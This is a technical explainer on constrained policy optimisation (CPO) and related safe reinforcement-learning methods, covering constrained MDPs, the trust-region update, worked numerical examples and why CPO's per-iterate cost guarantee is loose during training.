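# Constrained policy search in safe reinforcement learning: CPO, related algorithms, and the missing guarantee during training

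## What problem do constrained policy-search methods set out to solve?

Constrained policy-search methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate safety cost below a fixed limit. Researchers developed them for robots, vehicles and industrial machines, where a mistake during learning can injure someone or break something. The best known is CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017).

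In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. The agent chooses actions using a policy, written π, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

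*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes the two usual ways to add up rewards into a return. For episodes of fixed length, the return is the plain sum. For episodes without an end, the reward at step *t* is first multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. This keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Because the policy and the environment both involve chance, training tries to raise the expected return, $J_R(\pi)$.

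Policy search looks for a good policy by adjusting one step by step. The policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ, often thousands of them or more. The current policy acts for a batch of episodes. From that data the algorithm estimates the gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected return fastest, and moves a short way along it:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \, \nabla J_R(\pi_{\theta_k})$$

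Here α sets the step size. The update makes actions that led to high returns more probable, and the new policy then collects the next batch of data. Each policy in this sequence, called an iterate, has to act in the environment because its behaviour provides the data. This is harmless in a simulator, but Achiam and Held's paper describes a factory robot arm learning to assemble a product, where some of the movements it tries could damage the plant or hurt people nearby.

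### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. A cost is a number recorded at every step, like the reward but separate from it. With one cost *c* and one limit *d*, the problem is

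$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under π, with or without discounting. A policy that meets the inequality is feasible.

Small CMDPs with known transition probabilities could be solved exactly long before deep learning. Eitan Altman laid out the theory in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). One solves for how often the agent will be in each state and take each action there, rather than for the policy directly. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies, and the transition probabilities only add more linear equations, so the problem is a linear program and standard software finds the exact optimum.

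*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) stresses that the optimal policy may have to be random. Suppose a robot makes a single choice between a shortcut through a hazard, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a detour, with reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on expected cost is 0.5. Always taking the shortcut would exceed the limit and always taking the detour would earn no reward, so the best policy within the limit chooses each with probability 0.5.

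None of this carries over directly to a walking robot with a camera or a lidar sensor, because the robot has too many states to list and its transition probabilities are unknown. That leaves policy search with the inequality added as a constraint. This is difficult because the algorithm has to judge whether a new policy is feasible before that policy has collected any data.

### Why keep safety out of the reward?

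A simpler alternative to imposing an inequality constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm on $r - \lambda c$ with a fixed λ. One objection, from Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that a designer has no way to convert a safety requirement into the right λ and check it before training. If λ is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all.

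The range of penalty coefficients that work can be narrow. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the resulting policies earned reward but incurred very high constraint costs. With a coefficient of 5, they kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A value between 1 and 5 may well work for this robot, but testing each guess requires a training run. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) reports that a systematic search took seven complete runs to reach an acceptable coefficient in a different setting, training a neural network with at least half of its parameters removed.

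Sometimes searching for a better λ doesn't help, because no value singles out the best policy within the limit. For the robot with one choice, always taking the shortcut maximises the penalised reward if λ is below 1, and always taking the detour maximises it if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the penalised reward doesn't favour the coin toss over any other. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same kind of failure for a simple non-convex problem (one whose trade-off curve bends the wrong way), where every coefficient yields a solution that either breaks the limit or gives up far too much performance. Training a neural network is also non-convex, and checking whether the curve bends the wrong way near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

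They also argue that constraints improve accountability, which seems right for safety work. Raising a stated limit from 25 to 40 is a visible decision that somebody has to defend, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty often describes the problem better when it involves a soft preference or a quantity with no meaningful threshold.

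A common way to enforce a limit without guessing the right penalty is to adjust the penalty during training. The method multiplies the cost by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The multiplier rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The designer still chooses how fast the multiplier changes, but this choice is more forgiving than choosing a fixed penalty. On a classification task with a required average prediction, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. None produced the required average, though they grant that a finer grid might have found one that did. When they used the same 20 numbers as update rates for the multiplier, 15 produced it.

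The other objection from Ray and colleagues is that even a perfect λ describes only the policy at the end of training and leaves the earlier iterates unconstrained. They argue that constraints fix this as well, provided that the constraints hold during exploration. That condition matters because stating $J_C(\pi) \le d$ alongside the objective does not by itself keep the cost of an intermediate policy, such as the 40th iterate, below *d*.

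Ray and colleagues discuss a more basic objection to the approach, that constraints merely move the specification problem into the cost function. A central worry in AI safety is that designers write reward functions that look correct but produce unwanted behaviour. In a CMDP, the same designers must also write a cost function. If they get it wrong, the agent will be unsafe even while meeting every limit.

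They reply that separate costs work alongside methods for learning what people want, since any technique that learns a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function the same way. They also conjecture that separating "do" from "don't" makes the learning easier, and that the "don't" half transfers between tasks. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling something else.

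The part about transfer is plausible but conjectural, and the paper leaves combining constraints with learned specifications to future work. The complaint still holds, because constrained methods can only offer guarantees relative to the cost function as written. For example, one navigation task in the paper's own benchmark includes a fragile vase, but the cost function doesn't penalize hitting it. A robot could knock the vase over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record.

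### What can a limit of 25 mean?

That benchmark, Safety Gym, supplies the running example. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goal positions on a floor marked with circular hazards, which it can drive through. The layout changes at random each episode, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The cost is 1 for each step in a hazard and 0 for any other step. The limit *d* is 25, which allows the robot to spend an average of up to 2.5 percent of its time in hazards.

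"The robot respects the limit" could then be any of four promises.

| Promise | Condition | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Final policy | $J_C(\pi_K) \le d$ for the last policy $\pi_K$ | Once training is over, it averages at most 25 hazard steps per episode |
| Every iterate | $J_C(\pi_k) \le d$ for every *k* | The same average holds for each policy that acts during training |
| Every episode | $P\left(\sum_t c_t \le d\right) \ge 1-\delta$ | With δ = 0.01, each episode has at least a 99 percent chance of containing no more than 25 hazard steps |
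| Every step | $c_t = 0$ for every *t* | It never enters a hazard, in training or afterwards |

A guarantee on the final policy alone does not limit the harm done during training, as a guarantee on every iterate would. In Safety Gym, the simpler robots train for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and a run can end with a feasible policy after thousands of very unsafe episodes. *SHAPO* (2026) points out that every policy tried during training adds its own expected cost to the total, so safe exploration requires more than solving the CMDP.

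Two measures of that bill recur in the literature. The cost rate is all the cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps. For the robot, a run that sits exactly at the limit throughout has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Cost regret adds up, over the iterates, only the expected cost in excess of the limit:

$$\sum_k \max\left(0, \; J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)$$

If two iterates act for equally long, one with an expected cost of 45 and the other with 5, their cost rate is 0.025, which looks like perfect compliance, but their cost regret is 20. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* distinguishes cost regret from a weaker measure in which low-cost iterates can offset high-cost ones, and current work such as *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports the version without cancellation. Ray and colleagues still prefer the cost rate.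 They argue that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of danger, whether or not the cost falls below a threshold, but concede that a steady run and a wildly oscillating one can have the same cost rate.

The CMDP limits the average cost across episodes, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still have some very unsafe episodes. Suppose one policy for the robot clips the edge of a hazard for 25 steps in every episode. Another has no cost in 39 episodes out of 40 but spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining one inside a hazard, perhaps because one random layout in 40 traps it there. Its average cost is 1,000/40 = 25, so both policies are feasible and the CMDP treats them as equally safe. If the second policy spent more than one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard, its average cost would exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a similar example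 under the same limit of 25, in which a policy has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, for a mean cost of only 10.

The policy with the one disastrous episode satisfies the every-episode constraint if δ is 0.05 but violates it if δ is 0.01. It violates the every-step constraint for a thousand steps whenever such an episode occurs. A policy can also satisfy the every-episode constraint and still exceed the limit on average cost. If it avoids hazards in 95 percent of episodes and spends the other 5 percent entirely in them, it satisfies the constraint at δ = 0.05, but its average cost is 50, twice the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats limits on expected cost and limits on the probability of an unsafe episode as different problems. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations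 in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing the constraint, from an expected total to a bound that must hold with certainty at each step.

A guarantee that holds "with high probability" can still be about average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a theorem under which, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy chosen for execution meets the expected-cost limit. This is the every-iterate guarantee with a small chance of failure, and the paper makes clear that it does not cap the cost of any particular episode.

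Most constrained policy-search methods apply the safety limit to a policy's average behavior. CPO aims to keep every policy produced during training within that limit, while methods that learn a Lagrange multiplier alongside the policy aim only for the final policy to meet it. Mestres and colleagues write that neither kind generally guarantees that the constraint holds throughout learning. Even if every policy stayed exactly at the limit, the robot would spend a quarter of a million training steps in a hazard. Preventing violations at every step usually calls for a different mechanism, such as a shield, which checks each action before the robot takes it.

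## How does Constrained Policy Optimization update a policy?

CPO keeps costs down by choosing the next policy carefully, which it must do using data from the current one. Achiam and colleagues built CPO on TRPO, a reward-only algorithm that Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). In each update, CPO collects a batch of data, predicts how changing the policy would affect reward and cost, solves a small optimisation problem to find the best change, and checks the result against the same batch.

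### Predicting the cost of a policy that has not acted yet

The prediction starts from single actions. The expected discounted cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on is $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$, and $V_C^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity when π chooses the first action too. The difference is the cost advantage, $A_C^\pi(s,a) = Q_C^\pi(s,a) - V_C^\pi(s)$. An advantage of 3 means that taking the action adds three units of expected discounted cost compared with letting π choose. The reward advantage $A^\pi$ is defined the same way, using reward instead of cost.

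Sham Kakade and John Langford showed in 2002 that these advantages account for the entire difference between two policies. For a new policy π′ and an old policy π,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \sum_s \frac{d^{\pi'}(s)}{1-\gamma} \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\, A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi')$ measures how often π′ visits each state, with later visits counting for less. The proof of this performance difference identity starts from the advantage of an action, which equals the expected value of $c_t + \gamma V_C^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_C^\pi(s_t)$. When these terms are multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and summed along an episode in which π′ acts, every *V* except the first cancels, leaving the total cost of π′ minus $V_C^\pi(s_0)$. The average of $V_C^\pi(s_0)$ over starting states is $J_C(\pi)$.

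The identity is exact, but CPO can't evaluate the right-hand side, because the average runs over states that π′ would visit and π′ has not acted yet. CPO therefore averages over the states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visited. This gives the cost surrogate:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]$$

The actions are less of a problem than the states. $\pi_k$ chose the actions in the batch, and CPO corrects for this by weighting each one by $\pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$. An action counts double if the new policy is twice as likely as $\pi_k$ to take it in that state.

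The surrogate can underestimate a new policy's cost because it uses the old policy's state distribution. Suppose a robot starts at a fork. The left path is safe, and the right path leads to a gap between hazards, which the robot can cross slowly at cost 0 or quickly at cost 1. The current policy turns right with probability 0.1 and, at the gap, crosses quickly with probability 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.01. A new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, which raises the true expected cost to 0.04. Ignoring discounting, the surrogate is only 0.03. It adds 0.01 for the extra right turns and 0.01 for the extra fast crossings to the current cost, but it weights the extra fast crossings by the old policy's probability of reaching the gap, 0.1, instead of the new policy's, 0.2.

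The missing 0.01 is the product of the two changes. If each probability rises only to 0.15, half the original change, the error falls to 0.0025, a quarter of what it was. One of the proofs by Schulman and colleagues relies on the same observation, that the surrogate accounts for the first time the two policies choose differently in an episode and misses only the effect of later differences. The surrogate therefore has the same value and gradient as the true cost at the current policy. It can safely be used to predict the effect of small enough changes, but it doesn't show how small they must be.

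### The trust region

CPO handles this by restricting its search to a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogates to be relied on. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in state *s* is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)[s] = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}$$

The divergence is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. Going from 50/50 between two actions to 57/43 produces a divergence of about 0.01, the cap Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments. Measuring distance between action probabilities works better than measuring it between parameters, because a small change to one weight of a neural network can greatly change the robot's behaviour while a large change to another barely affects it.

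Achiam and colleagues first derive a more cautious update from the theory. It penalizes divergence between the new and old policies by subtracting one term from the reward surrogate and adding another to the cost surrogate. If the first policy is feasible and all the quantities are exact, this update never lowers the expected reward and never breaks the limit. But the penalties grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 40,000 at the paper's discount factor of 0.995, so the policy might barely change.

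Schulman and colleagues had run into the same problem with TRPO, and had replaced the penalty with a fixed cap δ on the divergence. They had also given up capping the divergence in every state, which would require a separate constraint for each one, and capped its average over visited states instead. CPO adopts both shortcuts. Let $L_C(\pi)$ be the cost surrogate above and $L_R(\pi)$ the reward surrogate, which has the same form but uses reward instead of cost. The update is then

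$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; L_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_C(\pi) \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

Without the cost constraint, CPO's update is the same as TRPO's. Because CPO drops the penalties, it no longer guarantees that every iterate stays within the cost limit, and only bounds how far one update can exceed it. TRPO has become a common base for safe algorithms. For example, the benchmark *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds CPO and six other methods on TRPO so that comparisons reflect only their safety components.

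### Solving for the step

Solving this problem directly is too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO solves an approximation that holds for small steps. Write *x* for the change in the parameters, $\theta - \theta_k$. Let *g* be the gradient of the reward surrogate, *b* the gradient of the cost surrogate, and $e = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, which is negative if there is slack. The practical problem is

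$$\max_x \; g^T x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^T x \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2} x^T H x \le \delta$$

Reward and cost are now linear in *x*. CPO approximates the divergence with a quadratic because its value and gradient are both zero at the current policy. *H*, the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives, is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly each combination of parameter changes alters the action probabilities. The trust region is now an ellipsoid centred on the current policy, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through it. CPO looks for the point furthest in the direction *g* within whatever part of the ellipsoid satisfies the cost limit.

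The problem is convex, so CPO can solve it through its dual, which replaces the thousands of unknown parameters with one price per constraint. Let ν be the price of predicted cost and λ the price of moving away from the current policy. Subtracting both charges from the predicted reward gives

$$g^T x - \nu\left(e + b^T x\right) - \lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2} x^T H x - \delta\right)$$

For given prices, setting the gradient with respect to *x* to zero yields the best step:

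$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda} H^{-1}\left(g - \nu b\right)$$

This has the same direction as a TRPO step on reward minus ν times cost. CPO is therefore choosing a penalty coefficient after all, but it chooses one for each update, from the constraint. To find the prices, substitute the step back into the expression above and minimise the result over λ > 0 and ν ≥ 0:

$$\min_{\lambda,\, \nu} \; \frac{q - 2\nu r + \nu^2 s}{2\lambda} - \nu e + \lambda \delta$$

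Here $q = g^T H^{-1} g$ reflects how much a step of a given size can raise reward, and $s = b^T H^{-1} b$ reflects how much such a step can raise or lower cost. $r = g^T H^{-1} b$ is positive when the best step for reward also raises cost.

With *m* cost limits there would be *m* + 1 prices to find. With a single limit, no numerical search is necessary. If the plain reward step already respects the limit, then ν = 0 and $\lambda = \sqrt{q/2\delta}$. If it doesn't, and some policy in the trust region does, then

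$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - e^2/s}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{r + \lambda e}{s}$$

(The closed-form solution in the CPO paper omits the factor ½ from the trust region, so its δ stands for 2δ here.)

### A two-parameter example

For a policy with two parameters, let *H* be the identity matrix, *g* = (1, 1), *b* = (1, 0) and δ = 0.02. The trust region is then a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\delta} = 0.2$. Raising either parameter by the same amount increases the predicted reward equally, but only raising the first increases the predicted cost. The three products are *q* = 2, *r* = 1 and *s* = 1.

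Suppose the current policy has 0.05 of slack, so *e* = −0.05. Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.141, 0.141), which has length 0.2 and points in the direction of *g*. It would raise the predicted cost by 0.141, almost three times the slack. The formulas give λ ≈ 5.16 and ν ≈ 0.742, and CPO takes the step (0.05, 0.194). This step changes the first parameter as far as the slack allows and uses the rest of the allowed distance on the second, which doesn't affect the predicted cost. The predicted reward rises by 0.244, compared with 0.283 for the unconstrained step. Shortening the unconstrained step until it met the limit would give (0.05, 0.05) and a gain of only 0.1.

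The step depends heavily on where the policy starts relative to the limit:

| Cost before the update | ν | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 under the limit | 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | 0.109 under |
| 0.05 under the limit | 0.742 | (0.05, 0.194) | +0.244 | at the limit |
| 0.1 over the limit | 1.577 | (−0.1, 0.173) | +0.073 | at the limit |
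| 0.3 over the limit | no solution | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | 0.1 over |

If a policy is 0.25 under the limit, no step inside the circle reaches the limit, so CPO makes the same update as TRPO. Under the surrogates, a policy that is 0.1 over the limit can return to the limit in one update and still gain some reward.

### When no step is feasible

From 0.3 over the limit, no allowed step is long enough. Reaching the boundary would take a step of length 0.3, and the circle has a radius of 0.2. In general, the problem has no solution if *e* is positive and $e^2/s$ is greater than 2δ. CPO then ignores the reward for one update and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the predicted cost most:

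$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}} \; H^{-1} b$$

In the example, this recovery step is (−0.2, 0), which still leaves a predicted excess of 0.1. If the gradients stayed the same, the next update would start from the third row of the table and remove the remaining excess. But to collect the data for that update, the policy that is 0.1 over the limit has to act for a whole batch, which was 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the CPO experiments. Recovery therefore limits only the number of updates a violation lasts, and each update can involve a good deal of unsafe behaviour.

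Achiam and colleagues justify the choice of direction by continuity. As the excess in the example grows from 0.1 towards 0.2, the ordinary CPO step approaches (−0.2, 0), so the recovery step continues from the point where an ordinary step is no longer possible. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the recovery step to a method that limits a high percentile of the cost as well as its average. If the method can't satisfy both limits, it reduces its estimate of the percentile while keeping the average within its limit. If it can't meet the limit on the average either, it reduces only the average. The paper states that none of these three kinds of update guarantees that the resulting policy meets the percentile limit.

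### Conjugate gradients and the line search

For a real network, *H* is the main computational obstacle. The policy for the four-legged robot in the CPO experiments had about 4,500 parameters, so *H* had about 20 million entries, and inverting it at every update is impractical. But the formulas need only the vectors $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, which are the solutions of the linear systems *Hy* = *g* and *Hy* = *b*. CPO solves these approximately using the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess along a series of directions that do not undo one another's progress. Each round needs only the product of *H* with one vector, which software can compute from derivatives of the divergence without storing *H*.

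TRPO solves one such system per update, for *g*, while CPO also solves one for *b*. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that even TRPO takes considerable computation, because each conjugate gradient iteration requires another matrix-vector product and the amount of computation grows with the size of the policy and the batch.

The resulting step is optimal for linear approximations of reward and cost, but both are nonlinear in the network's parameters, so CPO finishes with a backtracking line search. It applies the full step, recalculates the surrogates and the divergence for the new network on the same batch, and shortens the step until the constraints hold. Schulman and colleagues found that, without a line search, TRPO occasionally took steps so large that performance collapsed.

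OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, multiplies the step by 0.8 each time this check fails and tries up to 20 lengths, the last about 1.4 percent of the original. If none passes, the policy stays unchanged. When the current policy is under the limit, the reward surrogate must not fall and the cost surrogate may rise by no more than the slack. When the policy is over the limit, the reward surrogate may fall, and the check requires only that the cost surrogate not rise. A shortened step can therefore pass the check but leave the policy over the limit, even if the full step was meant to bring it back under.

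The line search also can't correct the error made for the robot at the fork. It replaces the linear approximation with the full surrogate, but the surrogate still weights each state by how often the old policy visited it. Detecting that the robot now reaches the gap twice as often would require data from running the new policy.

Errors in the gradients can also cause CPO to take unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues found that this happened with the four-legged and humanoid robots because one common way of estimating cost advantages greatly overstated the size of *b*. They fixed the problem by relying less on long sums of observed costs and more on a neural network that predicts future cost.

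The two-parameter example shows one way overestimating *b* can do harm. Suppose the policy is 0.3 over the limit and CPO estimates *b* as (2, 0), twice its true value. CPO then calculates that it can reach the limit within the allowed distance, so instead of the recovery step it takes (−0.15, 0.132), using part of that distance to increase reward. The policy ends up 0.15 over the limit, when the recovery step would have left it 0.1 over.

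### Cost shaping with a failure predictor

To leave some room for such errors, Achiam and colleagues constrain a larger cost than the one they care about. They add a term Δ, which is never negative, to the cost of each step:

$$c^+ = c + \Delta$$

In their experiments, *c* is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next *T* steps. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units learns this estimate from the agent's experience and continues training at every iteration. For the four-legged and humanoid robots, *T* is 20 steps.

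If the Safety Gym robot is driving towards a hazard and the network estimates a 0.6 chance that it will enter, the robot incurs a cost of 0.6 for that step while it is still outside. This spreads a sudden cost over the steps before it, which makes it easier to learn which earlier actions caused it. It also adds a safety margin. Δ never lowers the cost, so any policy whose expected total of $c^+$ is within the limit also keeps its expected total true cost within the limit.

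That argument holds however bad the predictor is, but the size of the margin depends entirely on the predictor's output. The margin would add no protection if the network always returned 0, and it could make the limit impossible to meet if the network always returned 1. In one task, where the four-legged robot gathers apples among bombs and the cost limit is only 0.2, Δ was multiplied by 0.01.

The predictor also needs unsafe states in its training data before it can detect that the robot is approaching one. CPO has a similar limitation. OmniSafe's implementation takes a plain TRPO step whenever the policy is under the limit and the cost gradient is close to zero. A batch with no unsafe steps can produce such a gradient, and the constraint then does not affect the update until the robot has entered a hazard.

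### A new multiplier at every update

In the table above, ν rises from 0 to 0.742 to 1.577 as the policy's starting cost goes up. CPO calculates ν from scratch at each update, using the latest *g*, *b*, *H* and *e*, so if a policy that was well under the limit is suddenly over it, the penalty on cost jumps immediately. Primal-dual methods, the usual form of the Lagrangian approach, can take steps in the same direction, $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, but they store ν and adjust it a little after each batch.

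Achiam and colleagues preferred to recalculate the multiplier at each update because a stored multiplier can be wrong for many updates in a row. Starting with a high multiplier doesn't necessarily solve this. After it has fallen, the agent may discover a new behaviour that requires a much higher multiplier, and the stored one may not rise quickly enough. They saw this happen when the four-legged robot learned to run. A stored multiplier also needs a learning rate, which is hard to choose because the limit has little effect if the rate is too low, and the agent becomes overly cautious if it is too high.

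Starting afresh makes ν depend on a single batch of data. If a batch happens to contain fewer unsafe steps than the policy's true average, CPO underestimates *e* and sets ν too low, whereas a multiplier that changes slowly averages out some of that noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also describes CPO as more mathematically structured than a common Lagrangian method but more complex to implement. Achiam had become more guarded about the comparison by his 2021 thesis, in which he repeats the original results in CPO's favour but adds that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis".

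## What does CPO's guarantee promise, and why does training still break the limit?

A theorem bounds how far one CPO update can push the expected cost over the limit. At the settings researchers use, the bound is too loose to rule out much, and the code also departs from the theorem in several ways.

The bound is Proposition 2 of the CPO paper. If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the trust-region problem exactly, then

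$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s \left| \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \right|$$

As before, *d* is the cost limit, δ is the cap on the average KL divergence and γ is the discount factor. To define ε, suppose the new policy chooses one action in state *s* and the old policy chooses all later actions. Then ε is the largest change this makes to the expected discounted cost, up or down, in any state. The whole fraction, called the allowance, is the most by which an exact update can exceed the limit.

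### Where the bound comes from

The proof compares the surrogate with the exact performance difference identity. The two differ only in whose state distribution they average over, and since no state's average advantage is larger than ε,

$$\left|\text{error}\right| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \left\| d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi} \right\|_1$$

The last factor adds up the differences in how often the two policies visit each state.

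The next step limits how far those distributions can drift apart. It uses the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. If the policies have a small chance of choosing differently at every step, the chance that the robot has ended up somewhere else grows as the episode goes on. Discounting limits this growth to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Achiam and colleagues prove that

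$$\left\| d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi} \right\|_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\right]$$

The paper's main theoretical advance is using the average divergence across states on the right side of the bound. Schulman and colleagues' bound for TRPO used the largest divergence in any state, which TRPO didn't control.

Pinsker's inequality bounds $D_{TV}$ by $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so capping the average KL divergence at δ keeps the average total variation distance to at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying the three factors gives the allowance. CPO requires the surrogate to be at most *d*, so the true cost is at most *d* plus the allowance.

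Each of these steps assumes the worst case, and the resulting overestimates multiply. For the robot at the fork, with γ = 0.99, the surrogate underestimates the new policy's cost by about 0.01. Applied to the actual distance between the two policies, the proof gives an error bound of about 2.2, even though no episode there can cost more than 1. The proof allows for a different choice affecting the robot's position for about the next hundred steps, but a wrong turn at the fork matters for only one step.

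### The bound in numbers

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99}{0.01^2} \; \epsilon \approx 1{,}400 \, \epsilon$$

A Safety Gym robot that never leaves a hazard has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the highest possible. A limit of 25 hazard steps in 1,000 is a rate of 0.025 per step, or a discounted limit of 2.5. The bound is therefore 2.5 + 1,400ε, which exceeds 100 once ε passes about 0.07, so every policy then satisfies it.

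An ordinary update can easily produce an ε of 0.07. Suppose that in some state the policy chooses with equal probability between two actions, one of which leads to an extra step in a hazard. Changing the probabilities from 50/50 to 57/43, a divergence of about 0.01, gives ε = 0.07. If that action leads to ten extra steps instead, ε is about 0.7. Because ε is a maximum over all states, a single such state is enough to make it this large.

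The bound worsens quickly as γ approaches 1. In this table, the limit always corresponds to spending 2.5 percent of the time in hazards, and δ is 0.01.

| γ | Highest possible discounted cost | Discounted limit | Allowance | Bound is empty once ε passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.25 | 13ε | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.5 | 1,400ε | 0.07 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5 | 5,600ε | 0.035 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 25 | 141,000ε | 0.007 |

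Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their own experiments, on tasks with limits between 0.1 and 10.

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, proved that this form of the bound cannot avoid the problem. The permitted error grows without limit as γ approaches 1, even after the discounted totals are converted to averages per step. They derived a different bound in which Kemeny's constant replaces the discount factor. This constant measures how many steps the agent typically needs to get from one state to another, so it is small when the agent can reach any state quickly. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) gives a bound for discounted returns that stays meaningful as γ approaches 1.

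So much of the looseness comes from the proof, not CPO itself. A bound of 1,400ε doesn't mean that CPO overshoots by nearly that much, and in the original experiments it usually stayed close to the limit. But the better bounds don't yet provide a usable number either. Zhang and Ross's bound requires the largest Kemeny's constant of any policy, and they describe calculating their penalty as impractical for high-dimensional problems.

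### The update that does keep every iterate feasible

The cautious update that Achiam and colleagues replaced with a trust region sets aside room for the worst-case error before taking a step:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] + \beta \sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)} \le d, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

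The left-hand side is never less than the new policy's true cost, so this update never breaks the limit. If the current policy meets the limit, the update can always satisfy the inequality by leaving the policy unchanged.

An update guaranteed to stay within the limit can change the policy very little. Suppose the policy is 0.25 below its discounted limit of 2.5, ε is 1, and the proposed update doesn't change the predicted cost. The whole margin of 0.25 is then available for the penalty, which permits a divergence of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. CPO would need the same value of δ to limit its allowance to 0.25.

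The length of an update is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so these updates are about 5,600 times shorter than CPO's. Covering the distance of 100 CPO updates in a straight line would take 560,000 of them. With a batch of 50,000 environment steps per update, that is 28 billion environment steps, compared with 10 million for a whole training run of a simple Safety Gym robot.

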